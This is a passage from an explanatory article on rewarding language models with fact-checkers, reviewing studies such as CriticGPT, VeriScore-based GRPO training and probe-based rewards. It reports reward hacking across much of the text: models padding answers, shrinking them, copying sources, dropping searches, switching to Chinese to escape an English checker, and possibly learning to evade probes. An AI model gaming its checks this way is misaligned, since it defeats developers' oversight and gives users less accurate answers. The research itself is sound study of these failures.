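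Rewarding completeness also favours longer answers, because they have more chances to include whatever the graders want. To correct for this, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions against a list of criteria. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. This discourages padding, but it would also penalise an answer whose extra 500 characters contained a necessary warning about warfarin, unless the warning earned more than 1.47 points.

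### Raters with a checker beside them

A rater and a checker working together could cover some of each other's weaknesses. In an early test on computer code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on mistakes in ChatGPT's programs. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described them. They then ranked several critiques of each program, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could much more easily tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded convincing.

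When contractors inserted bugs into programs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, even though these reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But an earlier rater had already noticed those bugs, so that comparison couldn't test whether CriticGPT catches errors that raters miss.

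McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% got a similarly poor rating.

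The difference between 24% and 6% overstates what the critique added. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably already worse than average. Reading a critique may also have persuaded some reviewers to mark down a good answer. Still, CriticGPT evidently found serious problems in training data that was about to be given to ChatGPT as examples of perfect answers. It also reported many problems that the reviewers didn't consider serious.

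CriticGPT reported some bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. This may mean that a ready-made list discourages people from looking for anything else.

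How much a checker helps depends on what the rater does with a flag. Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Suppose a rater working alone catches 40 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Add the invented checker from the previous section, which flags 80 of the false claims and 90 of the true ones, and assume that it and the rater make their mistakes independently:

| What the rater does | False claims caught | True claims rejected |
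|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 40 | 45 |
| Rejects every flagged claim and judges the rest alone | 88 | About 130 |
| Looks up every flagged claim, settles 90% correctly, and judges the rest alone | 80 | About 50 |

Deferring to the checker catches the most errors but nearly triples the number of true claims that the rater rejects. Looking up the flagged claims avoids most of those extra rejections but takes 170 searches. Deferring is easier for a rater who is short of time, but it turns the checker's wrong flags into wrong ratings.

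People can also ignore a program when it is right. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote treatment plans, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved the plans on average, but the doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. If they had included everything it proposed, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own advice. GPT-5.4 was acting as a chat assistant, not a checker, and the doctors sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. But a rater who dismisses a checker's correct flag similarly loses the benefit of its help.

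In the audit by Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, specialists usually chose well between their own verdict and the checker's, but they had the evidence for both sides and the training to judge it. A rater without that training may have only the checker's explanation, which can also be wrong. In Verma's test, GPT-5's explanations were often wrong when it accepted bad citations. The rater therefore needs to see the source passage, with enough surrounding text to tell, for example, whether a 2,400 mg limit applies to someone buying ibuprofen without a prescription.

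## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checker?

Raters who use a checker can still dismiss a correct flag or accept a wrong one. Developers can avoid both problems by using the checker's verdicts as the training reward, either replacing or supplementing the reward model that predicts raters' approval. A checker that looks up the ibuprofen dose should reject 2,400 mg no matter how well the sentence is written.

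Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried an early version of this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had small Llama models write several answers to each question, scored the answers with FActScore, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train each model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. On questions about medical conditions that were not used in training, Llama-2's wrong facts per answer fell from 6.75 to 3.47, while its correct facts rose from 11.75 to 12.53. When people checked the older Llama-1's medical answers, they found that accuracy had risen from 66% to 84%. The rise measured with FActScore was 27 percentage points rather than 18, so some of the apparent gain may have come from suiting the checker.

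### From sampled answers to an updated model

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers before training began. Many newer methods score fresh answers as the model changes. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
2. The checker scores each answer, and the score becomes its reward.
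3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A penalty usually limits how far the model can drift from its original version.

Suppose the reward is the plain factuality score and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | True claims | Factuality score | Difference from average |
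|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 12 | 75% | 0 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 100% | +25 points |
| C | 6 of 10 | 60% | −15 points |
| D | 13 of 20 | 65% | −10 points |

Training makes only answer B more likely, even though B contains the fewest true claims. B might say only that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug, relieves pain and lowers fever. A model can also score well by making vague claims, such as "the right dose depends on the person", or by padding its answer. Adding 12 true but irrelevant claims to answer A would raise its score from 75% to 88%.

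### Rewarding detail and relevance

One remedy is to reward more than the share of true claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this reward for an answer with T claims, of which F are supported:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer higher than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The weights λ and μ set how much these two terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

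With the first term alone, the short answer, B, still scores higher than A, 0.75 to 0.69. If λ is 0.1, A scores higher, 0.92 to 0.89. A also scores higher, 0.79 to 0.75, if λ is 0, μ is 0.1, and the judge prefers only A to the original model's answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to reason before answering. They first showed it examples of such reasoning, then used GRPO on about 4,000 questions, with four answers to each. VeriScore normally took two minutes to check an answer, so they built a version that took less than five seconds. These are the average results on six sets of test questions:

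| Training reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
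| With both (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The researchers' main model was the version trained with a reward for relevance but no separate reward for detail. It made more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. The model trained with DPO had almost the same share of supported claims (67.8%), but GPT-4o, which judged helpfulness in the final tests, preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

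The first term alone didn't make the model write fewer supported claims, probably because the "+ 1" gives longer answers a higher score when every claim is supported. Three true claims out of three earn 0.75, while 12 out of 12 earn 0.92. The model instead added less relevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term reduced this problem, but it brought back a kind of approval, this time from a language model, and nobody checked the final answers by hand.

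### Rewarding only answers without contradictions

Another remedy is to penalize only the claims that the evidence contradicts, so that the model isn't penalized for a true claim that the search fails to confirm. But the false claim about a three-day recovery from a sprained knee would also go unpenalized if no source addressed it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, combined this idea with an all-or-nothing reward:

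reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the evidence, and 0 otherwise

The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against up to eight retrieved passages, without splitting the answer into claims. One contradiction reduces the reward to zero, so padding can't make up for an error. Shorter answers are still more likely to receive the reward, and "I don't know" always receives it. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 12 claims has a 54% chance of receiving the reward, compared with 86% for one with three.

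The penalty for drifting from the original model therefore has to keep the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. With suitable settings, they got these results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Original | Trained on VeriScore | Trained on all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
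| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Helpfulness score (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

On biographies, the model's claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but its correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The claims it dropped were mostly wrong, though about five of the remaining 14 were still incorrect. On one set of short questions, it learned to decline 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%.

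Other versions of the reward were easier to exploit. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly. Even with the all-or-nothing reward, a false claim can earn full reward if the web pages that the researchers collected for the question before training don't address it.

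### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues retrained models with five published methods, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but not the all-or-nothing reward. On a common set of tests, none of the methods substantially improved on the original Llama-3.1-8B.

This doesn't refute the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, because the new run used only a tenth of their training. In a test closer to the original set-up, the share of supported claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the number of supported claims fell. The reward also increased with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so the model could score higher by padding its answers. There is little sign that it padded more than other methods that wrote long answers. Such claims appeared in 36% of its biographies,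 compared with as many as 46% for the other methods.

Giving the model source passages creates another shortcut. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of sentences that the passages supported. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy the passages, because a copied sentence is almost always supported. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and a measure of correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty for copying made it decline to answer 64.5% of questions.

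Pham and colleagues then rewarded a sentence only if the model had written it itself, the passages supported it, and it added information beyond the question. To test the last condition, they had the checker judge the sentence using only the question as evidence. If the sentence still passed, it got no reward. Across four models and five sets of questions, the median error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%. These figures come from judges that were not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the drop in errors.

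### A medical model that learned to avoid its checker

Ji, Kwak and colleagues, who built MedRAGChecker, tested medical checkers as rewards in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature and answer questions, with a reward that combined similarity to a reference answer with the checker's verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, each fix led to a new problem:

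1. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims gave the checker less to contradict. A penalty for very short answers raised it to 216.
2. The model then stopped searching in 98% of cases. A small bonus for searching fixed this, but answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
3. The model began to answer in Chinese, which the English-language checker couldn't judge properly. The researchers had to tell it to respond in English.

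One answer from the first stage was "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker accepted the answer's only claim, though the patient learns little from it about how likely the disease is.

A smaller medical classifier accepted fewer claims and didn't cause this behaviour. The model trained with it gave answers slightly closer to doctors' reference answers, scoring 0.600 for similarity, compared with 0.591 for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini. Ji and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. A third checker labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, so the model could learn almost nothing from its verdicts.

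A medical model trained to satisfy a checker doesn't always learn to game it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on whether retrieved evidence supported its reasoning. The model named 2.3 specific medical entities per sentence, against 2.1 for a version rewarded only for the final answer, so it hadn't become vaguer. Its overlap with the wording of the evidence was 0.31 before reinforcement learning and rose only to 0.34 afterward.

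### Training against a probe

The reward can also come from a probe, which predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire used probes this way in *Features as Rewards*. Their probes flagged doubtful claims by Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

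The full system made 58% fewer factual errors than the original model. Training the model to make fewer errors by itself accounted for 10 percentage points of this reduction. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote accounted for the rest, with 13 points from the corrections themselves and 35 from the model making fewer errors later in the answer. Without corrections, the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4, down from 63.6), so its errors didn't fall simply because it wrote less. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large model with web search.

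Training a model against a probe could change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects its uncertainty, while the model still writes the error. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model read the text and ran the reward probes on that copy. The model in training therefore couldn't earn a reward by changing its own internal activity, but it could still learn to write errors that the probes would classify as facts. The researchers saw no sign that it had learned to evade the probes, but acknowledge that it might with further training. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers, so errors that Gemini consistently missed would be hard to detect.

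### Is a checker harder to fool than a person?

The argument for training with a checker is that outside evidence doesn't change with an answer's wording. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training models on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. Several models trained with checkers made fewer errors even when people or different checkers judged them. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. Training with such a checker would seldom reward a false claim, at least at the start of training, but it would often penalize a true one.

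The opposing argument is that a checker that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate, because training favours any kind of answer that it wrongly accepts. The strongest evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, using rubrics that list what each answer should contain. A verifier decided which points an answer had covered, and three stronger models reviewed its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the three reviewers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited points early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

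A stronger verifier clearly helped, but it made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one. Both sometimes gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. Even with the stronger verifier, AI judges that didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's answers, and factual correctness fell as rubric scores rose. Rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include, so this result applies more to rewards for completeness than to claim-by-claim checking.

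A model trained to satisfy a checker doesn't always learn to exploit its weaknesses. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which only two of eight models learned to exploit a faulty checker without first training on another model's examples. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), some training runs raised the checker's approval but lowered correctness, while others raised both, depending on the model's starting point.

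Some errors could escape both the checker and the rater even if training taught the model no new ways to evade them. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims and a checker catches 80 of them, while raters catch 40% of both the claims the checker catches and those it misses. The checker and raters both miss 12 claims. If training removes the 80 that the checker catches, those 12 make up 60% of the 20 that remain. Readers are still better off because the model makes 20 false claims instead of 100. They would be worse off only if training also created enough new errors that neither the checker nor the raters could catch.

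There is little direct evidence on whether training a model to satisfy a checker creates new hidden errors. The gaming in these experiments mostly made answers short, vague, copied or irrelevant, which made them less useful but not necessarily false. Researchers could test for hidden errors by repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment with a checker as the reward and measuring whether people accept more of the model's wrong answers after training.

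Omissions are a more predictable problem, because a corrected ibuprofen answer could earn the full all-or-nothing reward without mentioning warfarin. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward that combines coverage of required points with the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. This reward could penalize the missing warning, but only if the list of required points for this patient includes it.

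A checker also loses its main advantage over a person when it accepts claims without outside evidence. *G-CARL* (2026) trains a model to explain medical reports, and its checker can accept a claim without explicit evidence if it classifies the claim as established medical consensus. If the checker has learned the wrong dose for a drug, for example, training could reinforce that error in the model.

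### Separate checkers for training and evaluation

If the checker that supplied the reward also grades the final model, every checker error the model learned to exploit counts as an improvement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the scores given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising while those given by other models levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model did best after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. A developer who looked only at GPT-4o-mini's scores would have chosen a late version over a better earlier one.

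The studies differ in how well they guard against this. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a Qwen verifier and tested with OpenAI models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing but ran VeriScore with Google results in both, so the two checks could share mistakes. Ji and colleagues state that they measured support with the same GPT-4o-mini checker they had used as a reward, so a high support rate for the trained model is weak evidence of accuracy.

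Using a different language model may not be enough, since the two verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study made similar mistakes. Results also depend on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. It would be safer to evaluate with a different model and different evidence, and to have experts examine a random sample that includes claims both checkers accepted. Developers should also save part of that evaluation for the end, because if they repeatedly pick the version that scores best on the second checker, they may also start to select for errors it misses.
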